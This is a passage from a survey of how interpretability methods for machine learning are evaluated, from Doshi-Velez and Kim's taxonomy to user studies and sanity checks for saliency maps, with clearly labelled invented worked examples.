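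The condition is also vague about how far a validation extends. People who can follow a small decision tree may not manage a large one, as the exercise in the ICML tutorial illustrated. The 2017 paper also applies the condition loosely. It gives the decision tree as an example of a possible proxy, but supports the claim that people have found trees interpretable by citing a position paper rather than an experiment.

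### One triage list, three verdicts

The three kinds of evaluation can disagree about the same model. Suppose a hospital wants a rule list to decide which pneumonia patients to admit, and an algorithm produces this one (the lists and all the results below are invented):

1. If the patient has asthma, send the patient home.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is over 65 and breathing fast, admit the patient.
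3. Otherwise, send the patient home.

The rule about asthma repeats the mistake from the pneumonia project of the 1990s. A rival list has seven rules covering oxygen levels, confusion, blood pressure and so on, but none about asthma.

A functionally-grounded comparison takes a second. Three rules are fewer than seven, so the short list wins.

For a human-grounded comparison, researchers recruit laypeople and describe a patient aged 70 who has asthma and is breathing fast. The correct prediction is "home", because the asthma rule applies first. People predict 96% of the short list's outputs correctly and 88% of the long list's, so the short list does better again. In a counterfactual version, the patient is 70, breathing fast and free of asthma, and the list predicts "admit". Researchers ask what would have to change for the patient to go home. Slower breathing and having asthma are both correct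 answers. The second is medically absurd, but a layperson who gives it gets full marks because the test measures how well people understand the model.

In the application-grounded trial, doctors decide whom to admit from a set of past cases, and a panel of specialists has settled the right decision for each. The doctors get 80% right without help and 87% with a colleague's written note. The long list raises their unaided score to 85%. The short list lowers it to 74%, because some doctors in a hurry follow it and send asthmatics home.

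| Test | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 3 | 7 |
| Outputs that laypeople predict correctly | 96% | 88% |
| Correct decisions by doctors using the list | 74% | 85% |

Counting rules and testing laypeople's predictions can also rank lists differently. A list with only two rules would be shorter than both of these, but if one rule were to admit anyone with at least three of eight symptoms, unless two of four other conditions held, people would probably make more mistakes predicting its output.

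Even the trial with doctors only shows how well the lists work for triage. Suppose the hospital instead asks 20 doctors to look for dangerous rules before anyone uses either list. With the short list, 19 of them object to the asthma rule. The long list also has a flaw, a harmful combination of conditions in its sixth rule, but only 8 doctors find it. The short list is a poor triage aid, but it helps doctors discover that the model behind it is bad. According to the argument from incompleteness, interpretability should make this kind of discovery possible.

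### A matrix of tasks and methods

Simpler tests can replace more demanding ones only if researchers know when their results agree. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore asked which proxy measures suit which applications, what a simplified task must keep from the real one, and which features of an explanation a proxy measure should capture. They proposed using data to answer these questions.

Their plan starts with a large table, or matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method, and each cell records how well people did that task with that method. One cell might record how well decision trees of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States. Researchers would then look for a few hidden dimensions that explain the pattern of results.

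Here is a small example, again with invented numbers. Each cell shows how much users' decisions improved, in percentage points, compared with having no explanation. The risk curves, one for each fact about a case, are like those of Caruana and colleagues.

| Task | Short rule list | Feature attribution | Risk curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside triage | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Removing abusive posts | 16 | 12 | 4 |
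| Studying gene data | 8 | 3 | 17 |

Matrix factorisation describes each task *i* by a few numbers *u* and each method *j* by a few numbers *v*, chosen so that their products come as close as possible to the cells. With two hidden dimensions, the formula is

mᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ₁vⱼ₁ + uᵢ₂vⱼ₂

In this example the fit is exact if triage has the numbers (3, 1), removing posts (4, 0) and gene data (1, 4), while the rule list has (4, 1), attribution (3, 0) and the risk curves (1, 4). Triage with the rule list, for instance, gets 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. Triage and removing posts have high first numbers, and both require someone to decide quickly about a single case. A researcher might guess that the first dimension concerns quick decisions and the second concerns seeing overall patterns.

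Researchers can then use the numbers to predict which methods will help with a new task. Suppose lawyers are checking loan decisions for discrimination, and in trials the rule list improves their work by 11 points and attribution by 6. If the new task's numbers are (a, b), then 4a + b = 11 and 3a = 6, so a = 2 and b = 3. The prediction for risk curves is 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 14 points, which makes them worth trying next. Doshi-Velez and Kim compared this to collaborative filtering, which websites use to predict how much someone will like a film from their own and other people's ratings.

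A real matrix would have to be much larger, because here twelve adjustable numbers reproduce only nine results, so a good fit proves very little. Factorisation also doesn't show what the dimensions mean or give a unique set of numbers. If a researcher adds each task's second number to its first, and subtracts each method's first number from its second, triage becomes (4, 1) and the rule list (4, −3). Their product is still 13, and every other cell is unchanged. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to work out what the dimensions mean by repeatedly guessing why certain tasks or methods go together and testing the guess.

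Doshi-Velez and Kim also expected the matrix to be expensive, because every cell needs a trial in a real application. With 20 tasks, 20 methods and 30 experts per cell, it would take 12,000 sessions with experts. They called for public repositories of real problems, similar to existing collections of datasets but with experts who had agreed to test methods for pay. One repository might hold clinical cases in which the system has the patient's record but only the doctor knows certain other facts. They thought crowdsourcing tools could overcome the technical difficulties. But crowdsourcing mostly supplies laypeople, as Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*.

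Even a complete matrix could give misleading results. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, supported the search for hidden dimensions but warned that the results would be biased unless the tasks, methods and measures were evenly represented. If most of the columns were varieties of rule list, for example, the strongest dimension might just describe differences among rule lists. Publication could worsen the imbalance, because journals favour the methods that score best and other researchers then imitate them.

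### What tasks and methods might have in common

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not want researchers to wait for the matrix. They suggested what its hidden dimensions might be, so that others could test these hypotheses in cheaper human-grounded experiments. They proposed four factors that might make tasks alike:

- **Global or local scope.** An astronomer may want to know which features govern the formation of galaxies in general, while a rejected applicant wants the reason for one loan decision.
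- **The area and severity of the incompleteness.** The gap may lie in the inputs, the constraints, the costs or elsewhere, and it may be large or small. Someone may be generally curious about how a self-driving car makes decisions, want to check that it drives safely in cities, or have an exact list of situations to check.
- **Time.** A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, but a scientist can spend hours on one.
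- **The user's expertise.** Experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

The factors for methods rest on the idea of a cognitive chunk, the basic unit of an explanation as its reader takes it in. There are five:

- **The form of the chunks.** A chunk can be a raw feature, a typical example, or a concept such as "neurological disorder" that stands for a group of diseases.
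- **Their number.** Counting is harder than it seems, because one typical example can contain far more information than one feature.
- **Compositionality.** An explanation may define a new unit from simpler ones and then use it, so that the reader has less to think about at once.
- **How the chunks combine.** People may find some relationships more natural than others, such as one in which a higher value never lowers the risk.
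- **Uncertainty and randomness.** Readers may or may not understand a probability or a margin of error.

The number of rules captures only one of these factors, so two triage lists of equal length can differ in all the others. Researchers later tested several of the factors in experiments with people.

The factors also create a problem for the matrix, because the number of chunks in an explanation depends partly on who reads it, whereas factorisation gives each method the same numbers in every row. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a user's experience affects which chunks the user has. To a doctor, "neurological disorder" may be one familiar idea, but a layperson may have to learn what it covers. Human-grounded tests have the same problem, since an explanation that overloads laypeople may suit experts.

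### What researchers did instead of filling the matrix

Nobody appears to have built the matrix. Several groups looked for an easier way to connect methods with tasks, and Doshi-Velez took part in some of this work.

In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) describe the matrix as a proposed project and its factorisation as an interesting hypothesis. They suggest that users specify the kind of explanation they want before anyone designs an algorithm. A chemist, for example, could use an existing query language for molecules to describe what an explanation of a molecule's classification should look like. The designer then builds a method that gives such explanations, or shows that none is possible. This avoids hundreds of trials, but it works only if users know roughly what would help them, which Naik and Turán expect in some forensic, medical and scientific work but not everywhere.

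*Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (2021) offers a taxonomy that links methods to use cases. It leaves researchers and users to establish in later studies which methods are useful for what.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), from Doshi-Velez's own group, still describes matching methods to tasks as "a grand challenge". It proposes that researchers identify the properties explanations need in each context, such as stability or completeness, and then check by computer which methods have them before running studies with people. These properties serve the same purpose as the hidden dimensions of the matrix, except that researchers name them in advance instead of discovering them in data. One obstacle is that researchers define the same properties in different ways.

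*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), which Doshi-Velez co-wrote, comes closest to a completed matrix. Participants rated how much each property of an explanation matters in different situations. For making decisions, they wanted explanations that were easy to understand, useful for the decision and open about uncertainty. For learning about a subject, stability and faithfulness also mattered. For assessing an entire system, faithfulness clearly mattered most. These answers are plausible and much easier to collect than the matrix's entries, but participants were reporting what they believed would help them. The doctors in the triage example might have rated the short list highly while making worse decisions with it.

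By 2024 the original approach seemed impractical even to Doshi-Velez. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), which she co-wrote, rejects simply running user studies to find out which properties matter for each new task. Its method generates explanations with different properties, tests them on the task in a computer simulation, and passes only the most promising ones to real users. This reduces the number of trials with people, but if the simulation is wrong about what people need, it may discard a useful explanation before anyone sees it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing networks, had warned that replacing people with simulated users gives over-optimistic results. That warning applies less strongly here, because real users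 still make the final evaluation.

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) argues that researchers still don't specify what an explanation is for or which properties it should have, and that nobody can meaningfully assess its quality until they do.

### Matching the claim to the evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also made recommendations that did not depend on the matrix, the main one being that the type of evaluation should match the claim. A paper that claims to help with a particular application should test its method in that application, or at least with people on a closely related task. A paper that claims only to have found a better way to optimise a certain class of models can use a functionally-grounded measure.

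In the triage example, the algorithm's developers could truthfully say that it finds shorter lists than its rival. To claim that people can follow its lists more easily, they would need the experiment with laypeople. They could not say that it helps doctors, and the trial would have shown the opposite. The rule lets researchers skip a clinical trial if they make a smaller claim.

The rule is lenient in letting researchers support a claim about an application with a simplified task. This is safe only if they know which features of the real task matter, which is one of the questions the matrix was supposed to answer.

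Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked researchers to describe their work in common terms, so that others could compare it. Papers should report:

1. how the problem is incomplete;
2. whether the evaluation involves a real application, a general study with people or a proxy measure;
3. the relevant task factors, such as time and expertise;
4. the relevant method factors, such as the form and number of cognitive chunks.

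A report on the triage list might state that the training data do not show how patients would fare without intensive care, and that laypeople tested the list. It might also state that doctors will use the list for quick decisions about individual patients, and that it consists of three rules built from recorded facts. A reader would then see at once that the testers are not the intended users.

In 2018 Doshi-Velez and Kim published a revised version as a book chapter. It keeps a taxonomy of evaluation and recommendations for researchers, but it ends with open questions and concrete problems for newcomers to the field, whereas the original ended with the recommendations. It also cites more of the earlier experiments with people, including one that compared how well participants understood decision tables, trees and rules.

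### The missing notion of faithfulness

The taxonomy has no separate category for faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, and none of the three kinds of evaluation reliably tests it. This gap matters a great deal for post-hoc explanations but hardly at all for a rule list, because the list is the model.

People who choose between two explanations usually can't tell which one describes the model accurately. Forward simulation is a better check because researchers compare people's predictions with the model's actual outputs, so an explanation that misstates those outputs will lower its readers' scores. But it can't catch an explanation that gives the right outputs for the wrong reasons, which was Rudin's complaint about the journalists' account of COMPAS. Doctors might also make better decisions with a text that describes pneumonia well even if it misdescribes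 the model.

A formula for faithfulness needs no human subjects, so it could count as functionally-grounded. But the condition that people should first validate the measure fits it poorly. Experiments can show that people understand short lists better than long ones, but a false explanation of a neural network may be as easy to understand as a true one, so experiments can't establish in the same way that an explanation matches the network.

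Herman raised the problem in the same year. In Herman's terms, a descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive explanation is less faithful in order to suit the user's knowledge or preferences. Shortening an explanation so that people can follow it already counts as persuasion, so persuasion is not always dishonest. But people tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, an explanation may do well in a test with people because it matches their expectations rather than the model.

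One remedy that Herman suggests is to make the influence of the user's expectations explicit. The algorithm that produces the explanation would minimise an objective that includes the term

C Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))²

where y_user is the output the user expects for an input, ŷ_expl is the output according to the explanation, and C, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly users trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% risk of death, the doctor expects 20%, and the algorithm adds this term to the squared difference between explanation and model. If C is 0, the explanation puts the risk at 80%. If C is 0.5 it says 60%, and if C is 1 it says 50%. Herman's worry about ordinary tests with people is that they can create the same pull towards the user's beliefs without anyone choosing its strength. The term also has practical drawbacks, which Herman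 acknowledges, since it is expensive to find out what a user expects and the result will be incomplete.

Herman's other remedy is to produce the explanation in two steps. An algorithm might first build a decision tree with 40 levels that imitates the model as closely as possible, and researchers would use a formula to measure its faithfulness to the model. They would then cut the tree to 10 levels and test the result with people. This separates the two questions, though researchers would have to measure faithfulness again to know how much the cut had reduced it.

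Murdoch and colleagues built the distinction into their framework, which has three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need something different from the same model. An improved method should do better on at least one criterion without unduly harming the others.

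The short triage list shows why it helps to separate descriptive accuracy, predictive accuracy and relevancy. Its descriptive accuracy is perfect, and its predictive accuracy may be high on hospital records in which asthmatics survived because of intensive care. Its relevancy depends on whether the doctor is treating a patient or inspecting the model. The experiments with people in the 2017 taxonomy mainly test relevancy, so descriptive accuracy needs separate tests. Murdoch and colleagues suggest generating artificial data from a known process, training a model until it predicts the data almost perfectly, and checking whether the interpretation recovers the process. This gives researchers a known answer to check against, but only for problems simple enough to construct. Murdoch and colleagues admit that descriptive accuracy is generally very hard to measure, and complain that researchers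 often just show a few hand-picked interpretations that look reasonable.

Other researchers kept the 2017 vocabulary but changed its meaning. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar say they use Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, but define functionally-grounded evaluation as a check of how well an explanation reflects the model, "more commonly known as *faithfulness*". Under this definition, the number of rules in a list is no longer a functionally-grounded measure, because it is unrelated to whether the list reflects a model. Checking LIME against simple models becomes a standard example of functionally-grounded evaluation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also apply the terms to properties of explanations as well as to types of test. They write that more abstract explanations tend to be more human-grounded and less functionally-grounded, meaning that they are easier for people to understand but may reflect the model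 less well.

The new definition covers faithfulness, which previously had no category, and the survey rightly recommends testing both faithfulness and usefulness to people. But the definition also drops the requirement that people validate a measure first. Measures such as sparsity still need that validation, and they no longer have a category of their own. When a paper is described as functionally-grounded, readers have to check whether it measured how simple its explanations are or how faithful they are to the model.

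A single score can also miss properties other than faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, treats faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people as different quantities and does not assume that one covers the others. Faithfulness is easy to check for some explanations. If someone claims that changing one word in a review would reverse a model's classification, anyone with access to the model can change the word and see whether it does. But for feature attribution, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found little agreement on which methods are faithful or even on how to measure faithfulness.

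## 2018 to 2021: first experiments on what people understand and what automatic scores measure

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested which features of an explanation might matter to its readers, then helped run the first experiments on the question. Other researchers then tested whether people who can predict a model's output also make better decisions with it, and whether pictures that seem to explain a neural network depend on the network at all.

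### Rules about aliens

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) report two rounds of much the same experiment. Doshi-Velez and Kim co-wrote both papers. The explanations were decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, and the reader had to find the rule that fit the case. One rule might be that an alien who is grumpy on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Another version with the same logical structure matched the aliens' symptoms with drugs. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to.

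They varied three things, all related to the factors that the 2017 paper had proposed:

- **Length.** In the 2019 round, a set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each recommendation listed 2 or 5 items.
- **New concepts.** These were the cognitive chunks. A set contained 1, 3 or 5 of them, either named or written out. For example, a set could define "windy" as checking the news or coughing and then use the word in later rules, or it could repeat "checking the news or coughing" each time.
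- **Repetition.** Each input condition appeared in between 2 and 5 lines.

The 2018 round used one task, verification, in which people saw the facts about an alien, the rules and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation followed. The 2019 round added two more. In the simulation task, people worked out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change its satisfaction with the recommendation. This task is easier than the counterfactual simulation proposed in 2017, in which people have to think of the change themselves.

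The researchers recruited 600 workers on Mechanical Turk for the first round and 900 for the second, and told them to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed only 367 people from the second round, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the task. These are the effects on response time in 2019, in seconds:

| Change to the rules | Recipes | Medicine |
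|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. (The text of the 2019 study names recipes, but its table of results points to medicine.)

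In 2018, each repetition of a condition added 2.4 seconds with recipes, which was statistically significant, and 2.1 seconds with medicine, which was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In 2019, repetition had no statistically significant effect. The two rounds' estimates for medicine are close, so the results agree more than the difference in significance suggests. Repeating a condition probably slows readers a little, but much less than a new concept does.

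People answered faster when the concepts were not named. Lage and colleagues had predicted the opposite, since a name shortens the rules that use it. They suggest that readers can find the answer in one long line when a concept is written out, but have to look at the definition and then the rule when it is named. The design may also have put names at a disadvantage, because every question concerned a new alien and each concept appeared only a few times, so learning a name was of little use. The result is a reason not to invent names for a single explanation, but it provides little evidence about concepts that readers already have.

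None of the changes to the rules clearly affected accuracy, probably because people took as long as they needed. The effects pointed in the same direction for recipes and medicine and for all three tasks, which is encouraging for the search for general principles. Designers of decision sets had been trying to reduce overlap between rules, which is a form of repetition, and Lage and colleagues advised them to focus on length and new concepts instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted this kind of evidence before anyone relied on a score computed without people. But it covers only one form of explanation, and it shows how quickly people can read the rules, not whether the rules help them.

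Both 2017 authors also took part in an attempt to do without proxy measures. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, looked for the model *M* that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M)

where the first term is high if *M* fits the data *X* well, and the second is high if people can quickly predict what *M* will output. Measuring the second term takes a user study for every model. The algorithm therefore collects many accurate models, has people try a few, estimates the response times for similar models, and uses the estimates to choose which model people should try next.

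Lage and colleagues also compared four proxy measures, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree and the number of features on the path to an answer. The best model by one measure sometimes ranked far down by another. In the experiments with people, response times seemed to support different measures on different datasets. The researchers report these results only as trends, so the evidence is weak. If the pattern is real, validating a proxy measure on one dataset is not enough, because it may fail on another.

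### Apartment prices and missed mistakes

People who can follow a model may still use it badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Workers on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. The simplest model was

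price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment in the test, and all participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

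For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. The model cannot take into account that three bathrooms are of little use in a one-bedroom apartment.

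The 1,250 participants in this experiment guessed the two-feature model's predictions best when they saw its formula. But they followed this model no more closely than they followed an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the two-feature model, because it was more accurate than they were. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not. On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no clear difference in how far people departed from the prediction.

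A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the formula did not affect how well they corrected the mistakes.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a possible reason. Half the participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again did worse when they saw the formula. With it, the formula made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the numbers in the formula distract people from the apartment itself. They had also considered anchoring. People who accurately guess the model's prediction have just written down the inflated price, which may influence their own estimate. But the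 formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

These results undermine the use of forward simulation to measure usefulness. Someone can simulate a model perfectly by multiplying three bathrooms by $350,000, without considering whether the price makes sense. A useful aid should help people follow a model's good predictions and correct its bad ones. People simulated the small, visible model best, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely, and seeing the formula made them worse at correcting a bad one. Researchers who had measured only simulation would have recommended this model and expected better decisions.

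The experiments used one type of model, laypeople and very few unusual apartments, and the harm disappeared after a small change in procedure. They show that a model can be easier to simulate without being more useful, but not that transparency usually does harm. The formula distracted people who were pricing apartments, but it helped the researchers look for the model's weak points. They designed the unusual apartments after seeing in the formula how much a bathroom added to the model's predicted price. This use of transparency is closer to the one Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind in their 2017 argument from incompleteness.

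### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers cannot show participants a neural network as a short formula, so they first have to find out whether a post-hoc explanation helps people predict the network's output at all. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that earlier simulation tests could not answer this. LIME, for instance, includes the predicted probability in its explanation, so people taking Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test can read off the answer.

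Their own design avoided this problem. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction, then with one. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations, although practice may also help some people the second time. The model was right on half the test inputs, so nobody could score well just by giving the true answer.

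The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, who gave 2,166 responses. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other methods:

- Anchor gives a rule that is usually enough to produce the same prediction.
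- The prototype method shows a similar training example.
- The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction changes.
- The composite method combines the other four.

Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, and the prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10, with a similar margin. On film reviews no method produced a clear improvement. Even the two significant results are uncertain, because the main results contain 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result at the usual threshold. The margins are also wide enough that the study could have missed real benefits from some of the other methods.

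In one of the failures, the network had classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that single word as its rule. The edited review replaced it with "teary" and made some other changes, and the prediction became negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict what would happen without the word. They needed to know which words the prediction depended on, but Anchor had only given them a word that was sufficient for it.

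Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. The composite method was among the highest rated, yet it did not clearly help people. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so the ratings were little guide to whether an explanation had worked. Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out a connection, but the uncertainty matters for forced-choice experiments, which rely on this kind of opinion.

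### Predicting the AI and making the decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) made the most direct early comparison between two kinds of evaluation in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They ran a simplified task and a real decision with the same pictures and nearly the same explanations. They called the simplified task, which people performed, a "proxy task", whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim had used the term for tests without people.

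Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. The question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it had classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, they saw the AI's answer and judged the meal themselves. Every participant who received explanations saw both types. The analysis covered 183 people in the simplified task and 102 in the decision task, 65 of whom saw explanations.

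| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI made an error, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. Accuracy did not differ between the explanations in the simplified task, but it differed greatly in the decision task when the AI was wrong. In the decision task, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, although the lists made them worse at catching errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

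Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the reversal. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the answer. A third study fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the simplified task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay attention.

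The comparison is good evidence that a human-grounded test can miss a difference that matters in use, but it counts against such tests less than the title suggests. Asking people in the simplified task which explanation they preferred would have led to choosing the similar plates, which were better for catching errors. People doing the real task gave the misleading opinions. The two experiments also used separate groups of people, and only one experiment revealed the true fat content, so attention was not the only difference between them.

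The decision task was also not fully application-grounded as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined the term in 2017. Its participants were laypeople judging photographs for a small payment, and trials with professionals came later. Buçinca and colleagues argue, however, that these laypeople were the kind of people such a system would serve.

The decision task did include control groups. People judged 46% of meals correctly on their own, 68% with the AI's answers, and 74% when they also saw explanations. Explanations helped overall, but people using them did no better than the AI would have done alone.

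### Testing explanations without people

Researchers were also developing automatic scores for explanations of images. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked ten people to outline the area in each of 100 pictures that mattered most for recognising the object. They then compared the outlines with the regions that LIME highlighted for an image classifier. About 39% of what LIME highlighted lay within the areas people had marked (a precision of 0.39), and it covered about 58% of those areas (a recall of 0.58).

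Once people have drawn the outlines, anyone can score a new method without further experiments. But the score measures whether an explanation matches what people would look at, and a network may rely on something else. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, LIME revealed a bad classifier by highlighting the snow. People asked to outline the wolf would have left the snow out, so this explanation would have received a low score.

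Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the connection with the network instead. Been Kim was one of the authors. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, and it marks the pixels that supposedly influenced the output most. The main test works as follows:

1. Take a trained network and compute the map for a picture, such as a photograph of a bird.
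2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until all the weights are random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

By the last step the network has lost everything it learned, so a map that depends on that learning should look very different. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

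The plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the calculation, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

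Some methods gave a mixed result because they multiply the gradient by the brightness of each pixel. Suppose a picture has four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The trained network's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the random network's are −1, 4, −2 and 1. Multiplying them gives

- trained: 0, 0, 3, −1.8
- random: 0, 0, −2, 0.9

The signs have reversed, so pixels that count for the prediction in one map count against it in the other. But both maps leave the dark pixels blank and mark the third pixel most strongly, so they look alike to anyone who ignores the signs. In the bird experiment, the bird's shape was still visible in such maps after the researchers had randomised several layers. People who judged the maps by eye could easily have taken them for explanations of what the network had learned.

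A method that fails the test is no use for finding faults in a trained network, because its map would be the same whatever the network had learned. Passing does not show that a method explains anything. A program that used the weights to generate random noise would pass, because its picture would change completely with the weights. Adebayo and colleagues therefore offered the tests as checks to run before using a method, rather than as a verdict on existing ones.

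These functionally-grounded tests check one part of faithfulness. They don't need to be validated with people first, because a picture that doesn't depend on the network's weights cannot explain what the network learned.

### Later checks on these results

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, added a placebo explanation made of random numbers, a control that earlier studies had lacked. They showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and asked them to choose the model that would be more accurate in the real world. The explanations showed the most important features as bars. Some came from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, some showed the weights of simple linear models, and some were random.

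People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP, 54.8% with the placebo and 50.9% with ridge regression, one of the linear models. The results also depended on which features the models used. Ridge regression did best, at 55.1%, when the models used only features with a value for every listing. After the researchers added eight features, most of them categorical, it fell to 46.7% while the placebo reached 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with a useless explanation simply picked the model with the lower error on the example in front of them, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. Without the placebo group, a researcher might have credited a score of 60% to the explanation.

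In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found that people could simulate a visible model better if it used few features. Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that showing fewer features helped people choose the more accurate model. The findings don't conflict, because the tasks are different, but they are another reason not to treat success at simulation as a sign that an explanation will help with other tasks.

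Later work partly overturned the earlier finding about guided backpropagation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had mostly used pictures of a single object, in which a map of almost any network may trace that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to identify, and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient. Whether a method passes therefore depends on the pictures and the task as well as the method.

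Researchers continued to use the original test and accept its result. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, still describes guided backpropagation as independent of the network's weights, and adds that methods which fail the test do very well on other automatic measures. Functionally-grounded scores can therefore disagree with each other, and whether any of them predicts what people will do is a separate question.

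Researchers also sometimes conclude too much when a method passes the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found that the maps changed greatly when the weights were random, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test cannot establish that, because random noise generated from the weights would have changed just as much.

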